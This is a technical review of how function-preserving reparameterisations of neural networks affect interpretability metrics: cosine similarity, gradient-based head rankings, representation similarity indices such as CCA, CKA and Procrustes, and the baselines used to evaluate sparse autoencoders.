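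RMSNorm's learned gains are not all 1. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if the gains are distinct and left in place, the only rotations and reflections that preserve the network's function are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. But we can multiply the gains into the weight matrices that come next and set them all to 1, and then any rotation preserves the function. A claim about the function must also hold after this rewriting.

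Even reordering coordinates and flipping their signs can change which ones are listed as important. Sweeney ranked the coordinates of four language models by a common attribution score, relabelled the residual stream and ranked them again. The two top-ten lists had no labels in common, but all ten entries matched once Sweeney converted the new labels back to the original ones.

Attention heads allow another kind of rewriting. A head computes a query vector $q$ at one position and a key vector $k$ at another, and their dot product determines how much attention the first position pays to the second. Multiplying one entry of every query by 10 and dividing the same entry of every key by 10 leaves all the dot products unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix $\Lambda$,

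$$(\Lambda q)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top} k) = q\cdot k.$$

Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries by an angle that depends on position. This leaves less freedom, but one can still scale and rotate each pair separately.

Rounding on a computer makes these equalities approximate, so researchers check them. In seven models, Sweeney's permitted relabellings changed the final token or class scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which isn't permitted because of the model's normalisation step, changed its final token scores by as much as 105.8.

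It isn't always so clear which rewritings to permit. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, considers networks in which the residual stream after each layer has its own scale, and concludes that the size of a matrix relating one layer's stream to the last layer's can't support any claim. An ordinary transformer doesn't quite allow this rewriting, because each layer adds its update to an unscaled copy of the stream, and the rewriting would need an extra multiplier on that copy. The multiplier doesn't change what the layers compute, so permitting it seems reasonable, but someone who insists on the standard architecture could consistently refuse.

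### Functions and mechanisms

The second premise is true by definition. Whether it is relevant depends on the claim, because interpretability researchers often want to know how a network computes something as well as what it computes. For example, one network could add numbers below 100 by carrying digits, and another by looking up the answer among 10,000 stored pairs. Their outputs would be the same, but a good score of mechanism ought to tell them apart. So giving different values to two networks with the same outputs is not enough to discredit a score.

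The argument still holds for the rewritings above, because they preserve the network's mechanism as well as its behaviour. After a reciprocal rescaling of its queries and keys, a head has the same attention weights and adds the same vector to the residual stream. After a rotation, every layer makes the same contribution in different coordinates. If a head's importance score changes under either rewriting, the cause can't be a change in the network's behaviour or in what each part contributes to it.

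### Isometries, similarities and affine maps

At a given site, these rewritings usually change every activation $h$ to $Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ a fixed vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts such maps into three groups, each containing the one before it.

An isometry can rotate or reflect the space and move its origin, and it preserves distances. A similarity can also multiply everything by one positive number, like a change from metres to feet, so it preserves angles and ratios of distances but not the distances themselves. An affine map can also stretch different directions by different amounts. It generally changes angles, but straight lines stay straight and planes stay planes.

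Yao and colleagues then audit the quantities that researchers commonly compute from activations, and record the largest group that leaves each one unchanged.

| Largest group that leaves the quantity unchanged | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | Exact rank; span; whether one subspace lies inside another; canonical correlation analysis |
| Similarities | Cosine between two directions; principal angles; leading principal subspace; effective rank; intrinsic dimension; nearest-neighbour agreement; linear CKA, an index for comparing representations |
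| Isometries | Length; distance; size of an intervention; rank above an absolute threshold; Procrustes distance; reconstruction loss |
| Reordering and sign flips of latents | The usual sparsity penalty on an SAE's latents |

Small differences in a score's definition can affect which changes to a network it ignores. Suppose the activations have variances of 4, 1 and 0.02 along their three main directions, and we estimate their dimension by counting the variances above 0.1, which gives 2. If we multiply all activations by 3, the variances become 36, 9 and 0.18, and the estimate becomes 3. Counting the variances above 1% of the largest one gives 2 both times.

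The entry for cosine applies to directions, such as the difference between two activations. The cosine between two raw activations also depends on where the origin is. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995. Anyone who reports cosines of raw activations needs a reason to treat zero as the right origin. In a model with RMSNorm, zero is a justified origin because the network divides each activation by a multiple of its distance from zero.

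### Four parts of a claim

Yao and colleagues use these groups to say what a complete claim about a representation $\phi$ must contain. It has four parts. The group $G$ contains the changes that count as mere redescription. The second part, $M$, is the kind of object the claim is about, such as a displacement, a line or a subspace, along with the rule for how it changes under $G$. The procedure $F$ extracts the object from the activations, and $P$ is the statement about the object. Two conditions must hold for every change $g$ in $G$ and every object $m$ in $M$. Extracting the object from the changed activations must give the changed object, so $F(g\cdot\phi) = g\cdot F(\phi)$. The statement must also be true of the changed object exactly when it is true of the original, so $P(g\cdot m) = P(m)$.

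For example, researchers often look for a refusal direction in a chat model by subtracting its average activation on requests it answers from its average activation on requests it refuses. If every activation changes from $h$ to $Ah+t$, the shift $t$ cancels and the difference $v$ becomes $Av$, so the procedure meets its condition for all affine maps. The statement about $v$ may stay true under fewer maps. "$v$ lies in the span of these five directions" stays true under every affine map, "$v$ has a cosine of 0.3 with the sentiment direction" only under similarities, and "$v$ is 5 units long" only under isometries. The whole claim can't hold under more maps than its most restrictive part does.

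The same list of numbers can also represent different objects. Yao and colleagues discuss a study by Arditi and colleagues that used a single difference of averages in two ways. They added it to activations in one experiment, where its length mattered, and removed its direction from activations in another, where only the direction mattered. Both interventions worked, but the first concerned a displacement and the second a line. The conclusion that there is "a single refusal direction" conflates the two.

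Probes and displacements change differently when activations are rewritten, which makes comparing them harder. A linear probe reads a property from an activation by computing $w\cdot h$. If the activations become $Ah$, the probe must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. Suppose a probe and a steering vector (a displacement that someone adds to activations to change the model's behaviour) are both (1, 1), and a rewriting doubles the second coordinate of every activation. The steering vector becomes (1, 2) and the probe becomes (1, 0.5), so their cosine falls from 1 to 0.8, even though the probe gives the same readings and the steering vector has the same effect as before. Comparing the two by cosine therefore requires a reason for using that particular geometry. Penalizing the size of the probe's weights adds a further dependence on the geometry.

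Researchers can't choose $G$ freely, because the architecture sets a minimum. This is the point of a proposition on architectural invariance by Yao and colleagues. Suppose a function-preserving change $\gamma$ turns the weights $\theta$ into $\gamma\cdot\theta$ and acts on the activations at some site by a fixed map. If, for some $\theta$,

$$P(F(\phi^{\gamma\cdot\theta})) \neq P(F(\phi^{\theta})),$$

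then the claim is not a property of the model's function. The group $G$ must therefore include every map that such changes can produce at that site. It may be larger, and a claim that survives a larger group is stronger. It's always possible to make a claim pass the two conditions by shrinking $G$ until almost nothing counts as redescription, so passing them means little unless one also says how large $G$ is.

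Yao and colleagues argue that specifying which changes a score should ignore does more than relabel assumptions people already make. Their example is a dispute over whether unrelated concepts lie at right angles in a language model. Park and colleagues chose a definition of angle under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues answered that directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and that a standard preprocessing step can produce the same effect. Once both sides state their geometry, they can argue about which definition of angle supports the claim and whether the result would also appear in data without any learned concepts.

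### Where cosine is safe

The residual stream is the easiest case. Rotating it preserves the angles between its vectors, and rescaling queries and keys inside a head doesn't change it. At other sites, permitted rewritings can stretch some coordinates more than others, which can change angles.

| Site | A rewriting that leaves every output the same | Effect on cosines between directions |
|---|---|---|
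| Residual stream | Rotate the whole stream | None |
| Output of RMSNorm | Move the gains into the next weight matrices | Can change them |
| Queries or keys | Multiply an entry of every query and divide that entry of every key | Can change them |
| Values, which heads copy between positions | Multiply an entry of every value and divide the matching output weights | Can change them |
| Units of a gated MLP (SwiGLU) | Double a unit's value and halve its outgoing weights | Can change them |

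The residual stream and the output of RMSNorm are one step apart and have the same number of coordinates, so "layer 12 activations" could refer to either. If a paper gives no more detail than that, readers may not be able to tell whether its cosines are meaningful.

A small example shows what can go wrong with keys. Take the key (1, 1) and ask which of two others, (1, 3) and (1, 0), is more similar to it. The cosine is 0.894 for (1, 3) and 0.707 for (1, 0), so (1, 3) is nearer. Now divide the second coordinate of every key by 10 and multiply the second coordinate of every query by 10. The keys become (1, 0.1), (1, 0.3) and (1, 0). The cosine is now 0.982 for the second key and 0.995 for the third, so the order has reversed. The head has not changed, however. A query that was (2, 1) is now (2, 10), and its dot products with the three keys are 3, 5 and 2 both before and after. (In a model with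 rotary encoding, the two coordinates would have to come from different pairs.)

This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during text generation by discarding some stored keys based on their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights for the same model could lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. They object to explaining the method's success by the geometry of the keys, but they don't dispute that it works well on existing models.

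They also offer a replacement, which measures how much difference it makes to attention if one key takes the place of another:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = (k_1-k_2)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k_1-k_2).$$

This is the average squared change in the dot product over the queries that actually occur. It depends only on dot products, so rewriting the queries and keys in a way that preserves those products doesn't change it. In the example, (1, 0) and (1, 3) differ from (1, 1) only in the second coordinate, by one unit and two units respectively, so (1, 0) is the nearer key unless every query has a second coordinate of zero. The original cosine ranking was therefore the opposite of the ranking by effect on attention.

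A score can be unaffected by one rewriting of a network's weights but change under another, even when neither alters what the network computes. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) proposes a score that compares how much of a head's query-key computation depends on position with how much does not. The score uses only the product of the query and key weights, so changing the basis for queries and keys doesn't affect it. In four models, its rank correlation with how strongly heads continue repeated sequences was between −0.55 and −0.74. But adding a constant to all the attention scores at one position also leaves the attention unchanged, and Bento notes that the proposed score is sensitive to this. Bento expects the problem to be small because training penalises large weights, which discourages components that don't affect the output,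 but this is a claim about training that can't be proved by algebra alone.

"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a similar problem in recommender systems. It studies linear models that predict people's interests from the product of two learned matrices. One training objective penalises only the size of the product. Multiplying a column of one matrix by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of the other by the same number then changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so the cosines between items are arbitrary. In one case, a particular scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A second objective penalises the two matrices separately. This determines the cosines, but their values depend on the form of the penalty.

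### Ranking heads by their gradients

The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Researchers rank heads by importance using the square root of the sum of squared gradients over each head's weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that the network's function does little to constrain this ranking.

Suppose we multiply a head's query weights by $c$ and divide its key weights by $c$. A change of fixed size to the larger query weights is now a smaller relative change, so the query gradient shrinks by a factor of $c$, while the key gradient grows by the same factor. If the gradients originally had sizes $g_Q$ and $g_K$, the head's new score is

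$$S(c) = \sqrt{\frac{g_Q^2}{c^2} + g_K^2c^2}.$$

Its minimum is $\sqrt{2g_Qg_K}$, and it has no maximum. Every value from the minimum upwards is possible for some $c$.

To prove Kim's theorem, note that a suitable choice of $c$ can give a head any score above its minimum. We can therefore pick a number larger than every head's minimum and assign the heads scores above it in any order, without changing the function. The theorem requires that both gradients of each head are non-zero and that each head can have its own $c$. In models where several query heads share a key head, it applies to groups of heads.

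Kim tested this on trained models by rewriting their weights, checking that the predictions stayed the same, and comparing the rankings before and after. Across 66 tests on attention layers of text classifiers, the median overlap between the two top-three lists was one head out of three. Two random choices of three from the 12 heads in a layer would share 0.75 heads on average.

Kim also used the scores to remove heads. The most extreme of 14 such tests used an ELECTRA classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. Kim removed the 22 lowest-scoring of its 144 heads, once using scores from the original weights and once using scores from rewritten weights. The two lists of heads differed in only four places, but accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to chance, with the original scores and only to 94.84% with the rewritten ones. Pruning by the original scores removed every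 head in the last layer, while pruning by the rewritten ones left two of those heads in place.

These tests used scaling factors between 0.125 and 10, which are much more extreme than anything in the original models. Kim needed factors only between 0.837 and 1.077 to give the paired weights equal size in eight public models. Factors between 0.5 and 2 still produced an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points in one pruning test on a different model, but they also extend beyond the natural range. The results therefore show that gradient rankings aren't determined by the function a network computes, but they don't show that many published rankings are wrong. The risk of a wrong ranking is greater for compressed models, because some compression tools deliberately move scale from one weight matrix to another.

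One remedy is to multiply the size of the gradient by the size of the weights, so that $c$ cancels. Another is to remove each head and measure how much the output changes. Both gave identical top-three lists in all 66 tests. The product corrects only for simple rescaling, so more general changes of basis can still alter it.

Another remedy is to rescale each head so that its query and key weights have equal size before computing gradients. This also restored complete agreement, but the ranking depends on the convention chosen. Suppose two heads have equal-sized query and key weights, with $g_Q=1$ and $g_K=2$ for head A, and $g_Q=3$ and $g_K=1$ for head B. Their squared scores are 5 and 10, so B ranks higher. If the convention were to make query weights four times as large as key weights, $c$ would be 2 and the squared scores would be 16.25 and 6.25, so A would rank higher. Equal size is the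 more natural choice, but while each convention gives a repeatable answer, neither shows which head matters more. Kim likewise warns that even when both versions of the weights give the same list of heads to prune, the list may be a bad one.

The argument appeared earlier in the debate about why neural networks generalise to new data. A common idea was that networks generalise when training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter little. Dinh, Pascanu, Bengio and Bengio objected in "Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets" (2017) that rescaling the weights can make such a region arbitrarily sharp. For example, suppose a network has two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so the loss is zero, but the greatest curvature is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Both networks generalise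 equally well because they are the same function, so curvature on its own cannot explain generalisation. Flatness might still predict generalisation among the networks that training finds, since training may never reach (10, 0.1).

### When the axes matter

Anyone whose score fails the test can give the same reply. Training produces one particular set of weights, and it may not treat all equivalent sets alike. AdamW, the standard training algorithm for language models, adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so a rotation changes what it does next. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, trained language models by taking steps in a rotated coordinate system that they updated during training, and training was 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with AdamW. The choice of axes therefore affects training, which makes it plausible that finished networks have features along particular axes,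 but training speed is only indirect evidence for that.

Axes can also persist when a model is trained further. Sweeney compared several models with their further-trained versions and found that between 96.2% and 100% of residual-stream coordinates still matched the coordinate with the same number. "Coordinate 17" is therefore a usable name within such a family, but not across models with separate origins. For Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which have 896 coordinates each, Sweeney found only 28 pairs that matched consistently across different kinds of text.

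Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a particular set of weights is a fact about that set, but they ask for evidence that it is stable across random seeds and training runs before anyone generalises from it. This seems reasonable, because someone who can't show that a cosine between keys stays the same when the network is rewritten in an equivalent form can still train the model five times and report how much the cosine varies.

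Some questions are about the weights themselves, such as whether two models can be combined by averaging their weights. The answer depends heavily on the parameterization. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of a copy of Llama-2-7B, trained it briefly on code, and tried weighted averages of the copy and the original. At worst, the loss was 6.14 higher than the losses of the two models would suggest. This excess disappeared when Sweeney undid the relabelling before averaging. A score meant to predict whether two models can be averaged should therefore respond to relabelling, even though the relabelling had no effect on what the copy could do.

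A score can also ignore too much. Suppose we run 1,000 inputs through two networks whose activations have 4,096 entries, and the 1,000 activations in each network are linearly independent. Some invertible matrix then maps the first network's activations exactly onto the second's, even if the second network is untrained. Any similarity score that ignores all invertible matrices must therefore give this pair the same value as two identical networks. Yao and colleagues, who take this point from Kornblith and colleagues, apply it to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on a shared representation of the world. If representations related by any affine map count as the same, convergence is almost guaranteed when there are few inputs, but if only isometries are allowed, models with different widths and training objectives will almost never converge. We therefore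 have to specify which differences between representations to ignore before we can test the hypothesis.

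## Measuring similarity between representations

Researchers who want to know whether two networks have learned the same thing often compute a similarity index, a single number based on both networks' activations on the same inputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change any of the common indices. The indices differ in which other changes to the activations affect them, so the choice of index can change which layers or models look most alike.

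### Three indices and what each ignores

To compare two networks, we run the same $n$ inputs through both. Let $X$ hold the activations of the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ hold those of the second. Subtracting each column's mean removes any dependence on the origin.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums of neurons, one from each network, then another pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This gives correlations $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_p$, where $p$ is the number of neurons in the smaller layer, and a common summary is their mean square:

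$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2.$$

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from pairs of inputs instead. The table $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, and CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

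Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$d^2 = \min_{Q}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*.$$

Here $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Many researchers first divide $X$ and $Y$ by their norms, which also removes differences in overall scale.

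Suppose the activations of layer A vary along two uncorrelated patterns, one with variance 16 and one with variance 1. Layer B has the same high-variance pattern, but its low-variance pattern is unrelated to anything in A. Layer C has both of A's patterns with their variances swapped.

| Index | Ignores | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (higher is more similar) | Every affine map | 0.50 | 1.00 |
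| Linear CKA (higher is more similar) | Shifts, rotations, reflections, overall scale | 0.996 | 0.125 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalised (lower is more similar) | The same as linear CKA | 0.12 | 1.06 |

A is identical to C and only half like B under CCA, but almost identical to B and very unlike C under the other two measures. All three calculations are correct, so whether A is more similar to B or C depends on whether the amount of variance in a pattern is part of what the layer represents.

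### Matching layers across training runs

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity index should not ignore every invertible linear map, as CCA does. One reason is that such an index can't distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one when neurons outnumber inputs. CCA scores can be misleadingly high even with fewer neurons than inputs. For two layers of unrelated random activations, with $p$ neurons each and $n$ inputs, the expected $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ is about $p/n$, which is 0.77 for 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs.

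CKA has a milder version of the same problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard formula approaches 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. In the example, the formula gives about $p/(n+p)$, or 0.43. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but comparisons with brain recordings often have few inputs because experiments are expensive. A corrected version of CKA ranges from −1 to 1, so it matters which version a paper used.

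Kornblith and colleagues also based their argument on how networks learn. Gradient descent tends to learn along high-variance directions first, and networks trained from different random seeds end up with similar large principal components. An index that ignores variance does not capture this similarity.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested similarity indices on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, an index was correct if it rated the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA 10.6%. Guessing among the nine layers would be right 11% of the time.

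Linear CKA became the usual choice after this. In the same paper, however, CCA often did better on transformers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models, reading the activations at four places in each sublayer. The percentages of correct matches were:

| Where they read the activations | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| After normalisation, before the learned gains | 87.8 | 78.6 |
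| After the learned gains | 87.8 | 95.6 |
| After attention or the MLP | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| After adding the result to the residual stream | 95.2 | 73.6 |

CCA did best at three of the four places. The models were compared on 75,804 tokens, far more than the width of any layer, so a shortage of inputs wasn't a problem. The top two rows differ only in whether the network has multiplied each coordinate by its gain. By construction, this step doesn't affect CCA, but it improved CKA's result by 17 percentage points. The gains could equally well be part of the next weight matrices, so a CKA score at this site depends partly on where the network stores them. The improvement also suggests that the gains contain information about depth that is consistent across seeds, which is a reason not to ignore them.

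The case for ignoring rotations is stronger. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained sparse autoencoders on one of nine Pythia-70m models that differed only in their seed, then applied them to another. The autoencoders reconstructed the second model's activations worse than a constant average would. After a single Procrustes rotation, their explained variance came within 0.025 of what they achieved on the original model. McCann also reports that 98% of the latents' decoder directions matched across seeds at a cosine above 0.5. A random rotation should have turned those directions too, so the match probably has some other explanation. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, likewise found that two language models from different seeds represented the same concepts in directions about 90° apart, even after the models were aligned by the directions they use to predict tokens.

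### Judging an index by what the network does

Matching layers by depth assumes that a layer's correct match is the layer in the same position. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) instead tested whether an index responds to changes that affect what a network can do. They compared CKA and normalised Procrustes distance with PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of a layer's activity.

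The indices gave different results for which layers of BERT, a 2018 language model, were most alike. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was closer to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of a copy trained from a different random seed. Under CKA, it was closer to the copy's layer 7 than to its own model's layers 4 or 10. A researcher could use the PWCCA result to argue that the seed matters more than depth, or the CKA result to argue that it matters less.

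They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance to the original exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. With PWCCA, this happened after about 55% of the components were deleted. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, had fallen from 80% to 75%. With Procrustes, it happened after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%, and with CKA after 97%, when accuracy was 63%.

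CKA can stay high even when most of a layer's components are deleted. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 16 and nine with variance 1, and we delete the nine small ones. CKA between the original and reduced activations is still 0.98, because it depends on squared variances, which are 256 for the large component and 9 for the others combined. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.40, on a scale where unrelated activations score 2. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that CKA depends quadratically on the variance of an altered component, while a close relative of Procrustes distance depends on it linearly.

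In a broader test, Ding and colleagues correlated each index with differences in accuracy. Procrustes had the best average on the six language tests, 0.580 against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. It came first on only one test but never last. That supports it as an all-round choice, though PWCCA is still slightly better for studying small components (0.870 against 0.860), and CKA is better for studying depth.

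### Changes that lower CKA but not performance

An index can also react to differences that the rest of the network ignores. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a copy of a layer's activations in which some of the points have moved a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy tends to

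$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of points in the smaller group, moved or unmoved, $\mu$ is that group's mean before the move, and $D$ is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. If one typical point out of 10,000 moves and $D$ is 25, the limit is 0.0005. The points can move in a direction that the next layer's weights map to zero, which leaves the output unchanged. They can also move parallel to the boundary between two classes, so that the same classifier still separates the classes by the same margin.

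A layer with an enormous outlier arguably does have a different representation. Normalised Procrustes distance is also sensitive to the outlier, and its corresponding cosine falls to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01, in the same limit. CCA would hardly change, because moving one point leaves at least $p-1$ of the $p$ correlations at exactly 1. The problem also occurs in ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues, who traced a block of apparently near-identical late layers in large image models to a few dominant inputs.

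Copying neurons has a similar effect. Suppose two networks use the same two unrelated features, with equal variance. One has ten identical neurons for the first feature and one for the second, and the other has the reverse. The next layer can average the copies, so the networks' outputs can be identical, yet CKA is 0.20. CCA, computed over the two features that the neurons span, would be 1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function.

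### Turning a similarity into a distance

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) raised a different problem in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ can violate the triangle inequality, which ensures that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A isn't far from C. Clustering methods often rely on this condition. Suppose A contains one pattern, C contains an unrelated one, and B contains both equally. The distances from A to B and from B to C are then both 0.29, but the distance from A to C is 1.

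Williams and colleagues describe a family of distances without this defect, called generalized shape metrics:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{T\in G}\lVert\phi(X) - \phi(Y)\,T\rVert.$$

The researcher chooses a preprocessing step $\phi$ and a group $G$ of rotations and reflections. Centring the activations and allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance. If $\phi$ also gives every direction equal variance, the result is closely related to CCA. Allowing only reorderings of the neurons gives a strict neuron-by-neuron comparison. The formula makes explicit which differences are ignored, but Williams and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher.

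Cosine-like scores can be fixed by converting them to angles. In the example, the angles from CKA are 45°, 45° and 90°, so the first two add up to the third. The conversion never changes which pair of layers is most similar, so it can't settle a disagreement between CCA and CKA, but it does change averages and the relative size of differences. To measure how far the effect of a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) extends into a language model, *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) counts the layers where average CKA with the unprompted model is below 0.95. It also proves that small changes lower CKA in proportion to the square of their size. A prompt that moves the activations twice as far in the same direction may therefore lower CKA about four times as much, while the angle roughly doubles.

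### Which index wins depends on the test

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 similarity indices on image, language and graph networks. Two of their six tests correlate an index's scores with differences in the networks' accuracy or outputs. Three test whether the index can separate groups of networks that were trained differently: some on random labels, some on altered inputs, and some on data with a planted shortcut they could use. The last tests whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar.

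Averaged over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Its advantage for language is also far from uniform. These are the results for BERT on film reviews, where higher is always better:

| Test | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes, scale removed | Procrustes, scale kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
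| Tracks differences in outputs | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Separates networks by label noise | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Separates networks by shortcut use | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Separates networks by altered training inputs | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Puts layers in order | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

PWCCA is the worst of the four on the first five tests and the best on the last. The two Procrustes columns differ only in whether the researcher first divides the activations by their overall size, which makes the index ignore differences in scale. Dividing helps on two tests and hurts on four. For a graph network called GraphSAGE, it raised the index's correlation with output differences from −0.18 to 0.63.

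Newer comparisons have ranked other indices first. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested which indices best distinguish families of models with different architectures or training methods. The best was representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older neuroscience method that correlates two networks' tables of differences between inputs. RSA had not stood out in ReSi. In ReSi's test on the image network ResNet18, the correlation with accuracy differences was 0.06 for RSA and 0.36 for CKA. RSA is mathematically equivalent to linear CKA under suitable centring, but the versions people run can differ considerably. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which proposes a new group of indices and tests them on ReSi and a second benchmark, still describes performance as very task-dependent.

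No single similarity index is likely to do best on every test, because the tests require different things. Kornblith and colleagues' test favours an index that ignores the random seed. Ding and colleagues included a test in which the models differed only in their fine-tuning seed, yet accuracy on one kind of unusual sentence ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. An index that ignored seeds completely would fail this test. The best guide to choosing an index is therefore the benchmark test closest to the claim one wants to make, rather than an average over tests.

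### The same features, packed differently

None of these tests directly asks whether two networks have the same features. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that CKA can get this wrong when networks are in superposition, with more features than neurons. They write the activation as $y = Az$, where $z$ holds $n$ feature values and $A$ gives each feature a direction among $m$ neurons. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs

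$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

The table $G$ contains the dot products between the features' directions. It doesn't include the features themselves, so the score depends only on how each network arranges them. If the directions in both networks are random, CKA is about $m/(m+n)$. Two networks with the same 1,000 features and 100 neurons each would score only 0.09, even though one could recover the features from either network if few enough were active at once.

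This can reverse a ranking. For two networks with the same 1,000 features, one with 450 neurons and the other with 150, the formula predicts a CKA of about 0.20. For two networks with 450 neurons each that share only 700 of their 1,000 features, it predicts about 0.22. The pair with less in common scores slightly higher because neither of its networks compresses its features as much as the 150-neuron network does. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations over several levels of sparsity. They suggest that the same effect could explain why larger models tend to look more similar to each other.

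The result assumes that the directions in the two networks arise independently, which Liu and colleagues note may not hold for networks with a shared design. They consider CKA a correct measure of how similar the activations are, but for questions about features they recommend comparing latents from sparse autoencoders. In simulations with known features, comparing latents restored most of the lost similarity. For most of 630 pairs of layers in the image models DINO and CLIP, one model's latents predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

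The evidence from the image models is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders in each pair together and required each model's latents to reconstruct the other model's activations as well as its own. They were therefore partly training for better prediction, although they measured it on new images. The autoencoders also had twice as many latents as the model had neurons, which gave the regression more input variables. Training the autoencoders separately would be a fairer test, but autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features, so a low score could come from differences between the autoencoders instead of the models.

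## Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Comparing networks by their sparse autoencoder latents is only useful if the autoencoders preserve what matters in the activations. Researchers usually check this with loss recovered or with explained variance, which measures how closely a reconstruction matches the activation. Both are percentages, so researchers have to choose a baseline that counts as 0%.

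### What the two scores measure

Explained variance compares the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0%, a perfect one scores 100%, and a bad one can score below zero. The score takes little compute because the network only has to run as far as the chosen site.

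Explained variance stays the same when the activations are shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled and the SAE is adapted to match. Stretching a single coordinate usually changes the score because errors in that coordinate get more weight. At the output of RMSNorm, explained variance, like CKA, therefore depends partly on where the network stores its gains.

Loss recovered needs the whole network. The same text goes through it three times: once unchanged, once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at the chosen site, and once with the activation at that site ablated. If the average losses are $L_{\text{orig}}$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{abl}}$, the score is

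$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

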